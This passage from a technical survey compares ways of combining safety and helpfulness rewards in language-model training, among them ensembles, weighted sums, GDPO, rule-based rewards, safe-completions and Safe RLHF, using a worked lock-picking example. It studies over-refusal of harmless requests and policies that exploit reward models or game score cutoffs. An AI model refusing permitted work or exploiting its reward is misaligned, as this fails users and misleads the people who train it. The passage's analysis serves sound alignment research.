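At 0.1, the approximation falls below B's lowest score of 0.10, which the full formula can never do. Hahami and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a ten-member ensemble in which eight members rate a response highly and two flag it. They still recommend the approximation as the default for small ensembles, because a few scores give little information about a distribution beyond its mean and variance. For safety, though, a split in which a minority of members flag a response is one of the most important cases. The full formula seems the better choice there, and it is just as easy to compute.

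Hahami and colleagues also suggest using the same β for the opponent as for the policy's KL penalty, so that the developer has one less number to tune. They acknowledge that the two βs play different roles and need not be equal. Coste and colleagues' results suggest that the two should differ. With a KL penalty of 0.01, the derivation with a shared β would set the variance multiplier at 50, but Coste and colleagues got good results with 0.5. The derivation shows what each rule assumes, but the developer still has to choose the degree of pessimism by testing.

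### Limiting movement instead of lowering the score

The developer can also leave the score alone and restrict how far the policy moves in response to it. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, multiply each response's KL charge by the variance of its reward:

score − variance × log(probability under the current policy / probability under the starting policy).

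The penalty for making a response more likely is then larger when the ensemble members disagree about its score. The researchers illustrate the benefit with three possible responses, where the worst one also has the noisiest score. A policy that didn't account for the variance in the scores ended up worse than its starting point in 39% of simulations, compared with 0.15% for one that did.

They also trained 80 policies with the ordinary KL penalty and 80 with the weighted one for each of several combinations of language model and reward model. The weighted penalty consistently made the results vary less from run to run. Less variation doesn't imply a better average, and the researchers note that the ordinary penalty may achieve higher rewards when the scores are accurate.

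Their formula for the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(score/(β × variance)), so the result depends on where the score scale has its zero point. In the lock example, score divided by variance is 375 for A and 5 for B, so the formula would favour A, which every member scores as unsafe. The formula omits the baseline that the exact solution subtracts from each score before dividing by the variance.

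In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee and colleagues include such a baseline. Their training reward is

(score − baseline) / variance,

where the baseline is the average score of the responses to the prompt, with more weight on those whose scores have low variance. They prove that, for small policy updates and normally distributed errors, moving the policy in proportion to this quantity minimises the risk of ending up worse than the starting policy. The proof needs a different limit on movement from the usual KL penalty. The practical version keeps the KL penalty, so it loses the exact guarantee.

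They compared this method with ordinary training and with a variance penalty, using a separate reward model as the truth. The table gives the risk of ending up no better than the starting policy:

| Policy | Limit on movement | Ordinary training | Variance penalty | Variance-aware reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | Tightest | 15.5% | 15.7% | 14.8% |
| | Loosest | 37.8% | 37.2% | 24.7% |
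| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Tightest | 27.7% | 26.7% | 7.0% |
| | Loosest | 64.3% | 62.3% | 4.7% |

The variance penalty hardly helped, but this wasn't a fair test of the rule that Coste and colleagues used. Each run took its score from one of the 20 heads and used the others only to estimate the variance, so the score didn't benefit from averaging. The multiplier was only 0.1, and the heads were weak, agreeing with human preferences on 58.6% of held-out pairs. A comparison with the ensemble mean would show whether dividing by the variance adds anything to averaging.

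In simulations where variance was unrelated to true quality, raising the penalty's multiplier to 1 increased the risk, in one case from 16% to 29%. Subtracting the variance pushed the policy away from good and bad responses alike. A penalty helps only if the reward models tend to disagree more about responses they overrate.

The variance-aware reward for the safety scores in the lock example is about −2,700 for A, −3 for B, 300 for C and 2,400 for D. D's reward is eight times C's, mainly because D's standard deviation is 0.008 and C's is 0.016. Three members are too few to measure this difference reliably. Setting a minimum variance of 0.01 would change the rewards to −55, −1.6, 25 and 33.

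B's reward stays close to zero in both cases. With the minimum, B counts as almost as dangerous as A, whereas the variance-aware reward does little to change how often the policy writes B. That is reasonable if the starting policy is already safe. If the starting policy often gives answers like B, the developer will need a separate rule for doubtful responses.

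## Combining the safety and helpfulness scores by formula

Each response now has one helpfulness score and one safety score, but training needs a single reward. The choice of formula matters little for a response that scores well on both or badly on both. It matters a great deal for one that is helpful and possibly unsafe, like B in the lock example. The mean scores there are:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety |
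|---|---|---|
| A: fully detailed answer | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| B: detailed explanation | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| C: general overview | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| D: bare refusal | 0.10 | 0.98 |

B scores 0.20 higher than C on helpfulness and 0.40 lower on safety. A developer who picks a formula is deciding whether that trade is worthwhile. Many would want C to rank first, because it tells a worried homeowner something useful and gives a burglar little to act on.

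### Weighted sums

The simplest formula is

reward = w × helpfulness + (1 − w) × safety.

| Weights | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 helpfulness, 0.5 safety | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 helpfulness, 0.2 safety | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.28 |

With equal weights, C ranks first. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on safety, B ranks first, and even A, which every safety model scores as unsafe, ranks above C. The weights set a fixed rate at which helpfulness makes up for lost safety. Here, an extra 0.1 of helpfulness makes up for losing 0.4 of safety, whether safety falls from 0.9 to 0.5 or from 0.5 to 0.1.

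As w rises from zero, the winner changes from D to C at 0.12, from C to B at 0.67 and from B to A at 0.91. C wins over a fairly wide range of w here, but that range will differ for other prompts, and the developer has to choose one w for all of them.

*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) describes training a vision-language model to ask clarifying questions about risky requests. The reward adds safety and helpfulness terms, subtracts a penalty for refusing harmless requests, and adds a small bonus for asking fewer questions. When the safety weight was about equal to the over-refusal penalty, the model swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests, so the researchers made the safety weight much larger.

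In *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), by contrast, lopsided weights made training noticeably unstable and lowered the final scores. The reward there includes terms for non-maliciousness, consistency and usefulness, and the lopsided versions gave one term four times the weight of each of the others. The paper's examples favour consistency or usefulness, so they don't show that a large safety weight would have failed. The right weights depend on the scales of the scores, so a developer couldn't copy them from either paper.

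### Score scales as hidden weights

Suppose the helpfulness model produced scores out of 100 while the safety scores still ran from 0 to 1. With equal weights, the totals before halving would be 94.1 for A, 90.5 for B, 70.9 for C and 11.0 for D. A would rank first, and the safety scores would hardly affect the totals.

The same thing can happen less visibly when both scores run from 0 to 1, because each score's influence depends on how much it varies among the responses to one prompt. If the safety scores all lie between 0.45 and 0.55 and the helpfulness scores range from 0.1 to 0.9, helpfulness will determine almost every comparison. Calibrating the ensembles doesn't fix this, because the chance that annotators call a response safe and the chance that they prefer it to another are different quantities.

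Many developers now train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each response. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music into computer programs, points out that if the developer adds different rewards together before normalising, those with high variance can dominate regardless of their stated weights.

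Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, reverse the order. They normalise each reward separately within the group, multiply the results by the weights and then add them. They also normalise the totals across the whole training batch, which keeps the size of the updates steady. For the lock example, the first steps give:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised helpfulness | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.12 | −1.67 |
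| Normalised safety | −1.48 | −0.34 | 0.80 | 1.03 |
| Sum with equal weights | −0.65 | 0.37 | 0.92 | −0.64 |

C wins, and it would still win if the helpfulness scores were out of 100, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor of 100. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, B would still win. Normalising makes the effective weights match the stated ones, but the developer still has to choose them.

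GDPO also distinguishes between some reward combinations that GRPO treats the same. For example, if two responses are scored on two pass-or-fail rewards and the first fails both, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the second passes one or both. GDPO gives −1.41 and 1.41 when the second passes both, so passing both counts for more than passing one.

In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learning to call software tools, GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%, averaged over five runs. The two rewards started on different scales, from −3 to 3 for correctness and from 0 to 1 for format. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation instead reduced correct formatting to 0%.

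Normalising each reward separately, as GDPO does, can't resolve a direct conflict between the two rewards. Liu and colleagues mention a case where two responses earn only the first reward and a third earns only the second. Every total is 1, so GRPO provides no learning signal. They say that GDPO would preserve the difference, but with equal weights its normalised scores cancel (0.58 − 0.58 for the first two responses and −1.15 + 1.15 for the third). Two dangerous answers and a bare refusal would produce this pattern, and only unequal weights would shift the policy towards answering or refusing.

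Normalising safety scores within each group can also magnify small differences. Suppose four answers to a cooking question have safety scores of 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99. After normalisation, the highest and lowest are 2.8 standard deviations apart, which is more than the gap in safety between A and D in the lock example. Training would then reward differences that are probably noise. A developer can avoid this by dividing by a fixed standard deviation, measured once over many held-out prompts.

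Weights can also fail because one goal is easier to reach than the other. Liu and colleagues trained models on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. The policy reached nearly the maximum reward for length within about 100 steps, while correctness fell at first. With a 7-billion-parameter model, reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on the share of overlong answers, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly raised it.

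Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. On AIME, a set of competition problems, accuracy with GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

Safety is often the easier goal, because the policy can reach it by refusing. Copying the maths experiment would therefore mean rewarding safety only when the answer is also useful. That would suit harmless requests, but it would remove the reward for refusing to help someone hurt people. The developer can instead reward helpfulness only when safety reaches a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.6 and equal weights, A gets 0.05, B 0.25, C 0.80 and D 0.54. A high helpfulness score can no longer make up for a low safety score, but the refusal, D, comes second, and a policy may find refusals much more easily than answers like C. Liu and colleagues tested tool use, maths and coding, so how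 either version works for safety is an open question.

### Fitting the weights to written rules

Developers can also fit the weights to examples. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, started from a reward model that OpenAI had trained only for helpfulness, on data without unsafe requests. They then added terms for written rules:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

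Many of the features are a language model's estimates of the probability that a simple statement about the response is true, such as that it refuses or that it criticises the user. Mu and colleagues used separate sets of features for requests that the policy should answer, refuse briefly or decline with sympathy (for example, when someone mentions self-harm). The formula can therefore raise the reward for refusing a dangerous request and lower it for refusing a harmless one, which a single safety weight can't do.

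To fit the weights, they generated four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts, designed so that the rules put them in a known order. The loss for each pair is

max(0, 1 + reward of the worse response − reward of the better one).

Suppose the helpfulness model scores a dangerous answer 2.0 and a good refusal 0.5. Without any rules, the loss is 2.5. If the grader gives the answer a 0.95 probability of containing forbidden content and the refusal 0.02, a weight of about −2.7 on that probability reduces the loss to zero. If the helpfulness scores were twice as large, the weight would need to be about −4.3. Fitting the weight therefore automatically accounts for the scale of the helpfulness scores.

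The researchers also tried setting the weights by hand, from 1 for an ideal response down to −1 for one with forbidden content, and then multiplying them all by 10. Policies trained with hand-set weights generally refused more harmless requests than those trained with fitted weights. With the weights multiplied by 10, the policy was about as safe as one trained on human safety labels and refused far fewer harmless requests.

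In the main experiment, members of the research team judged the responses without knowing which policy had written them. F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two figures:

| Training | Responses without forbidden content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| With rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

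The rules gave the best balance as measured by F1, but F1 treats a forbidden answer and a needless refusal as equally bad. It even ranks the policy with no safety training above the one that produced no forbidden content. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, the policy trained with rules produced forbidden content in about 4% to 5% of responses, compared with about 0.2% to 1.2% for the policy trained on human labels, depending on the automatic grader. A developer who considers forbidden answers much worse than refusals might prefer the human labels.

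Those labels needed correcting first because the first policy trained on them refused every harmless request in the test set. Only a third of the harmless prompts came with a refusal as an example of a bad response, so the reward model saw three times as many good refusals as bad ones. Safety data made up only 1% of its training set. Rules directly lower the reward for refusing a harmless request, so the developer doesn't depend on the reward model learning to do so from balanced examples.

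### Weighting the rules within a safety score

When a safety score is itself a sum over several rules, such as respect for privacy and avoidance of discrimination, those rules need weights too. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, propose a method called ENCORE that gives less weight to rules whose scores are spread more evenly. They measure the spread by entropy:

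H = −Σ p × log p,

where p is the share of responses that get each score. The entropy is zero if every response gets the same score and highest if all scores are equally common. The weight of each rule is proportional to exp(−H/2).

Suppose one rule gives 90% of responses a score of 1 and the rest a score of 0, and another gives each of the 11 scores from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 equally often. Their entropies, with natural logarithms, are 0.33 and 2.40. If these are the only two rules, their weights are 0.74 and 0.26.

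The idea came from an experiment in which Li and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model score about 70,000 pairs of responses on ten safety rules. The higher a rule's entropy, the less often its scores matched people's preferences. The correlation was −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on the other. It remained strong with a smaller scoring model and when they doubled the number of rules.

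They also offer a proof that training would give high-entropy rules almost no weight. But the proof assumes that such a rule doesn't score better responses higher than worse ones, and high entropy alone doesn't imply this. For example, a rule could spread safe responses evenly over the top half of the scale and unsafe ones evenly over the bottom half, which would give it the highest possible entropy and still separate them perfectly. The evidence for the method is therefore the measured correlations.

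On the safety part of RewardBench, ENCORE was right on 88.5% of pairs, against 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for weights from a trained network. About three quarters of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five subsets, questions that a model shouldn't answer, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. Most of the rest came from a larger subset of harmless prompts that sound alarming, where accuracy rose from 70.4% to 72.4%. A reward model trained from the same base model on comparisons alone was right on 13.6% of that larger subset, so using separate rules helped far more on these prompts than the choice of weights did.

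A rule that always gives the same score has zero entropy, so it gets the largest weight. It adds the same amount to every response's safety score, so it doesn't change their order. But it takes weight from the other rules, which shrinks the differences between safety scores, so safety will count for less when the developer adds helpfulness. Li and colleagues think constant scores are unlikely in practice. ENCORE doesn't specify how much weight the resulting safety score should get relative to helpfulness.

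### A switch between the two scores

For Llama 2, Meta used one score or the other instead of adding them. Its team tagged prompts that might draw out unsafe responses. The reward is the safety score if the prompt has a tag or if the safety score is below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Meta then converted the rewards back to an unbounded scale and standardised them, which doesn't change their order. For the lock example, the rewards before that step are:

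| Prompt | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untagged | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Tagged | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

C, the compromise, never gets the highest reward, whether or not the prompt is tagged. On an untagged prompt, B does, because helpfulness alone ranks every response above the cutoff and B's extra detail doesn't count against it. A and D get the same low reward of 0.10, A from its safety score and D from its helpfulness score. On a tagged prompt, the refusal gets the highest reward, and C gets no credit for being more useful than a refusal.

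The roast answers in Llama 2's appendix follow the same pattern. On an untagged prompt, the personal insults with a longer reminder have a safety score of 0.18, just above the cutoff, so the formula uses their helpfulness score of 0.66, which is higher than the milder jokes' 0.48. On a tagged prompt, the refusal with general advice scores 0.93, slightly higher than the milder jokes' 0.91.

The reward also jumps at the cutoff. If A's safety score were 0.14, its reward would be 0.14, but at 0.16 its reward would be 0.94, the highest of the four. A small change in wording that lifts the safety score just past the cutoff can therefore raise the reward a lot, while making the response safer after that doesn't raise it further.

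Meta measured the cutoff on its safety test set and found a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55. At that recall, 550 of every 1,000 unsafe responses fall below the cutoff and 450 pass. The precision means that 89% of the responses below the cutoff are unsafe, so about 68 safe responses would fall below it along with the 550. On untagged prompts, the reward for the 450 depends only on how helpful they are. The Ponzi answer, with a safety score of 0.21, would pass and receive a reward of 0.98.

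Raising the cutoff would flag more unsafe responses but also more safe ones. In Meta's separate test with a cutoff of 0.5, only 96 in 1,000 unsafe responses passed. A cutoff of 0.15 makes sense only if the tags catch most of the dangerous prompts, and the precision and recall figures don't measure how well the tags do this.

### Choosing the reward by prompt

DeepSeek dropped the cutoff for its R1 model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a helpfulness model trained on 66,000 pairs of responses and a safety model trained on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe. Every general prompt belongs to either the helpfulness dataset or the safety dataset, which determines which model scores the response. A would win with 0.94 if the lock question were in the helpfulness dataset, because no safety score would apply, and D would win with 0.98 if it were in the safety dataset.

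The company used these rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final reinforcement learning stage, because more steps with them could lead the policy to exploit the reward models. This limited the damage from errors in either score but didn't resolve whether a given prompt should get the safety score or the helpfulness score.

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, split the rewards in a similar way. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason before answering. On harmful prompts, the reward comes from a moderation system that rates several kinds of harm from 0 to 1. The reward is 1 if the response's highest rating is below 0.1, and otherwise 1 minus that rating. On harmless and ambiguous prompts, the reward comes from a general reward model.

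Because the safety reward is flat for harm ratings below 0.1, a bare refusal earns no more than a safe, useful answer. If C's harm rating were 1 minus its safety score, C would just miss the full reward. With a harm rating of 0.09, it would tie with D. A tie doesn't reward usefulness, though. When the researchers trained only on harmful prompts, the reward soon levelled off, the responses became much shorter and the policy refused harmless requests as well.

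With split rewards, the mix of prompts sets the balance between safety and helpfulness, as weights otherwise would. Kim and colleagues varied the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90% and found that a larger share made the policy safer but also more likely to refuse. Mu and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they changed the ratio of prompts the model should refuse to prompts it should answer. A developer who adds harmful prompts to the training data therefore also changes the priority of safety, perhaps without meaning to.

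Kim and colleagues also tried using the general reward model for every prompt, and the trade-off between safety and refusals was close to that of the split rewards. Splitting mainly gave a wider range of settings, including safer but less helpful ones. It therefore helps control the balance, but there is little sign that it improves the best balance available.

In *AlphaAlign*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), the reward on harmful prompts depends on whether the response refuses. A program detects refusals by looking for set phrases. On harmless prompts, refusals lose reward, and other answers gain some if their helpfulness is above the group's average. If the lock question were labelled harmful, only D would earn the refusal reward, and C would get no more than A. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* notes that reinforcement learning methods that teach models to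 reason about malicious intent have only partly reduced over-refusal.

All of these methods depend on a label for the prompt, and the lock question has no obvious one. The label decides which goal counts at all, so a wrong label means scoring the response on the wrong goal, not just balancing the two goals slightly worse.

### Multiplying the scores

A product needs no label for the prompt:

reward = helpfulness × safety.

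This gives A 0.09, B 0.45, C 0.63 and D 0.10, so C scores clearly highest. Raising helpfulness by 0.10 adds 0.09 to the reward at C's safety score but only 0.01 at A's, so the policy gains little reward from making a dangerous answer more helpful.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), a paper on keeping responses from growing too long, makes a general argument for multiplying rewards instead of adding them. Adding lets the policy compensate for a low reward by raising the other, and multiplying removes this shortcut. If each reward is either 0 or 1, the product is 1 only when both are 1, so it acts as a hard cutoff. With graded scores, it acts as a gradual cutoff. In the paper's experiments with a reward model, hard cutoffs at several levels did worse than multiplying and made responses too short.

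Multiplying the scores can also favor a compromise that no weighted sum would. Suppose the policy generates only A, D and a new response E, which scores 0.50 on both goals. E's product is 0.25, more than twice that of A or D. With equal weights, the sums are 0.52 for A, 0.54 for D and 0.50 for E, and with any other weights, A or D still scores higher than E. It is less clear whether E should be chosen, since its safety is in doubt.

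When the formula multiplies the two scores, their zero points matter, even though their scales don't. Raw reward-model scores can be negative, and a response that scores −2 on both goals would get a reward of 4, the same as one that scores 2 on both. The developer therefore has to convert each score to a range that starts at zero, where zero means no helpfulness or no safety.

Even then, A and D score almost the same, at 0.094 and 0.098. A policy that hadn't yet produced anything like C would get barely more reward for the refusal than for the dangerous answer. Squaring the safety score is one remedy, since it lowers A to 0.009 but D only to 0.096.

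Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) addressed this through their definitions of the scores. Their paper, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describes the method OpenAI used to train GPT-5, which multiplies helpfulness by safety. The safety score is 1 for a response that fully follows the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and something in between for a minor or borderline one. A response can earn a high helpfulness score either directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well or offering safe alternatives.

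If A counts as a definite violation, its reward falls from 0.09 to 0. If D explained its refusal and suggested having a locksmith check the door, its helpfulness score might rise to 0.60 and its reward to 0.59. The formula therefore rewards more helpful refusals, whereas Meta's switch rewards only safety on a tagged prompt.

OpenAI also changed what counts as unsafe. Its old policy on illegal activity depended on whether the user was seeking advice on wrongdoing. The new one depends on whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harm. If a user asks about car thieves' most effective strategies, the model can give a broad overview of well-known methods, much like C. If the user states a harmful intent, the model should refuse to give even a general answer.

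### How well safe-completions worked

Yuan and colleagues compared training with refusals to training with safe-completions in two ways. In a controlled comparison, they trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in this safety training. They also compared two released models, o3 (trained with refusals) and GPT-5 Thinking (trained with safe-completions), which differ in many other ways. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, sampled four responses to each and had a reasoning model grade the responses.

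In the controlled comparison, safe-completions improved safety on ambiguous prompts and left it about the same on harmless and malicious ones, apart from a small decline on malicious prompts about illegal activity. Safe responses to malicious prompts were more helpful by over one point on a scale from 1 to 4. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

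Part of the gain in helpfulness follows from the grading scale. A bare refusal gets 1, safety education gets 2 and useful alternatives get 3, so a policy trained to explain its refusals will score higher almost automatically. The human evaluation is a better test. Three to five reviewers compared responses to each of 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, without seeing OpenAI's policy:

| Model | Responses rated safe | Rated more helpful |
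|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusals | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. Responses that reviewers called clearly unsafe became 33% less common in the controlled comparison and 50% less common in the released models.

The unsafe responses also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled comparison on the same prompts, safety was unchanged and helpfulness rose by about half a point.

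These are good results for the method as a whole, but they don't show that multiplying is better than adding. The safe-completion version also learned from different example answers before reinforcement learning, and nobody trained a version that added the same scores in a weighted sum. The graded safety score, the credit for indirect help and the example answers could each account for much of the improvement. *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, OpenAI's shorter account for general readers, presents the method as the next step after the rule-based rewards the company developed for GPT-4, but doesn't compare the two directly.

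A product of the two scores is also unreliable if the safety score is wrong, and answers like C may be less safe than they look. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions of 115 tasks, tested 20 language models on them, and multiplied each response's helpfulness by a safety score of 0 or 1. The best model, GPT-5.4, averaged 0.56, and the average across models was 0.42. Models can give little safe help with malicious requests, so even a perfect model would score below 1.

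The models often gave general answers to ambiguous requests, and the grader judged many of these unsafe even though they contained no instructions. Such answers can still reveal how something works or where its weak points are. Responses that turned the request into a safer task and answered that task in detail were unsafe much less often. For the lock question, that would mean explaining how to choose and fit a better lock instead of summarising how burglars open the old one. If the safety ensemble had learned to score any answer without step-by-step detail as safe, its 0.90 for C would be too high, and the product would reward a general answer to the original request over a detailed answer to a safer one.

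### The formulas side by side

The figures so far use mean safety scores. Using the lowest safety score instead changes the winner for two of the formulas. With Meta's switch on an untagged prompt, B's lowest score of 0.10 falls below the cutoff, and C wins. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, A wins, because taking the minimum lowers B's safety score by 0.40 and A's by only 0.02. So a pessimistic safety score can't make up for a weight that is too small, and here it moves the reward toward the most dangerous answer.

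| Formula | Helpful but unsafe (A) | Borderline (B) | Safe refusal (D) | Winner, mean safety | Winner, lowest safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.52, just below the refusal | 0.70, second | 0.54 | C | C |
| Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.77, above C | 0.82, first | 0.28, far behind | B | A |
| Switch, untagged prompt | 0.10, caught by the cutoff | 0.90, safety ignored | 0.10, level with A | B | C |
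| Switch, tagged prompt | 0.10, last | 0.50, helpfulness ignored | 0.98, first | D | D |
| Helpfulness dataset | 0.94, first | 0.90, second | 0.10, last | A | A |
| Safety dataset | 0.10, last | 0.50, third | 0.98, first | D | D |
| Product | 0.09, or 0 for a definite violation | 0.45, second | 0.10, more with a good explanation | C | C |
| Helpfulness plus rules | Loses reward for forbidden content | Depends on how the grader reads the rules | Gains or loses, depending on the request | Set by the rules | Set by the rules |

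## Maximising helpfulness under a limit on harm

With a weighted sum, the developer has to decide how much helpfulness makes up for a given loss of safety. It may be easier to decide how much harm is acceptable and then train the most helpful policy within that limit. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, brought this approach to language models from other areas of reinforcement learning.

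### How Safe RLHF works

In Dai and colleagues' project, annotators labelled each response safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm. They also ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

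The helpfulness rankings are the training data for an ordinary reward model. The harm rankings and the safety labels are the training data for a cost model, whose loss for each pair is

−log σ(cost of the more harmful response − cost of the other) − log σ(s₁ × cost₁) − log σ(s₂ × cost₂),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The comparison term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The label terms fix the zero point, by treating each label as a comparison with an imaginary response exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe. A cost of 2 then means roughly an 88% chance that a response is harmful, and a cost of −2 means roughly 12%.

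Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less. They couldn't guarantee this for everything the policy might write, so they limited the average instead:

maximise mean helpfulness, subject to mean cost ≤ limit.

They solve this with the Lagrangian method, which replaces the limit with a price on harm. The policy trains on the reward

helpfulness − λ × cost,

where λ, the multiplier, is never negative. The algorithm alternates between updating the policy and updating λ. It raises λ while the recent mean cost is over the limit and lowers it while the mean is under.

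For the lock example, harm can be 1 minus the safety score, which gives 0.90 for A, 0.50 for B, 0.10 for C and 0.02 for D. The rewards are:

| Multiplier | A: fully detailed answer | B: detailed explanation | C: general overview | D: bare refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
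| 8 | −6.26 | −3.10 | −0.10 | −0.06 |

Response A scores highest when the multiplier λ is below 0.1, B between 0.1 and 0.5, C between 0.5 and 7.5, and D above 7.5. For any fixed λ, the reward ranks responses exactly as a weighted sum would. A multiplier of 0.5 corresponds to a weight of 0.67 on helpfulness, where the weighted sum also switched from B to C. With a limit on harm, however, the developer sets the limit and training finds the weight.

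Suppose the limit is 0.30, λ starts at 0.2 and the policy always writes B. B's harm is 0.20 over the limit, so if each update adds half the excess to λ, λ reaches 0.6 after four updates, and C now earns the higher reward. If the helpfulness scores were twice as large, B would earn the higher reward until λ reached 1. The updates would keep raising λ to that point, whereas a fixed weight would need retuning.

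Dai and colleagues' own rule changes the logarithm of λ by the product of the step size, λ and the excess over the harm limit. This keeps λ positive but makes it slow to rise from a low value. When λ is 0.1, a small excess moves it only about a hundredth as far as when λ is 1.

### What it achieved in 2023

Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. Annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. In human comparisons, the final model's Elo rating, which is based on wins and losses, was 364 points higher than the original's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. Those gains correspond to beating the original about 89% and 80% of the time.

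The multiplier can't account for all of this improvement, because the researchers also collected new preference data in each round and, from the second round, added prompts that had broken the previous model. Their comparison with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, is a better test. The extreme weights improved one goal but worsened the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than Safe RLHF in GPT-4's evaluations. In theory, some fixed weight should give the same final policy as the limit. The advantage may therefore come from the multiplier reaching a value between those tested, or from changing the weight during training.

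### The limit applies to the average

Suppose the policy writes B and C half the time each. Its mean harm is 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.30, which meets a limit of 0.30 even though every B exceeds it. Training can converge to this mix. At a multiplier of 0.5, the two responses get the same reward, so with a KL penalty, a policy that starts out equally likely to write either will remain so.

A limit on mean harm across prompts can be met even if some answers are very harmful. If nine prompts in ten are ordinary questions with a harm of 0.02 and the tenth always gets an answer like A, with a harm of 0.9, the mean is 0.108. A limit of 0.11 would allow all of those dangerous answers, and adding more ordinary questions to the training data would lower the mean and make the limit even easier to meet.

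Raw costs make this worse because they have no lower bound. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give the example of two responses with costs of −10 and 5. The mean is −2.5, which is below a limit of zero, but the second response is almost certainly harmful. They call this "safety compensation". In one of their experiments, the starting policy already met the average limit even though nearly half its responses were unsafe, and training with that limit made it no safer.

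Their remedy is to charge only for harm above the limit, separately for each response:

helpfulness − λ × max(0, cost − limit).

With a limit of 0.30, the excess is 0.60 for A, 0.20 for B and zero for C and D. C beats B once λ passes 1. D, a refusal, never beats C, because it earns nothing extra for being further below the limit. Safe responses also can't offset unsafe ones, so the even mix has a mean excess of 0.10 and λ keeps rising. Because the mean excess can't be negative, under this formula λ never decreases, even if the only remaining violations are false alarms. Peng and colleagues report better safety than strong baselines on two models, and say that finding a policy with no violations is extremely hard, if not impossible.

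### Testing the limit on held-out prompts

Safe RLHF also gives no assurance that the finished policy meets even the average limit, since training estimates the mean from samples. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF. They set some prompts aside and train on the rest with a deliberately pessimistic limit:

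mean cost + K × standard deviation ≤ limit.

The standard deviation here measures how much cost varies from one response to another, not how much the ensemble members disagree. K depends on the batch size, the number of held-out prompts and the confidence the developer wants.

The trained policy then answers the held-out prompts, and a t-test gives an upper bound on its true mean cost:

sample mean + t × standard deviation / √(number of prompts).

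If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the earlier model or collect more data.

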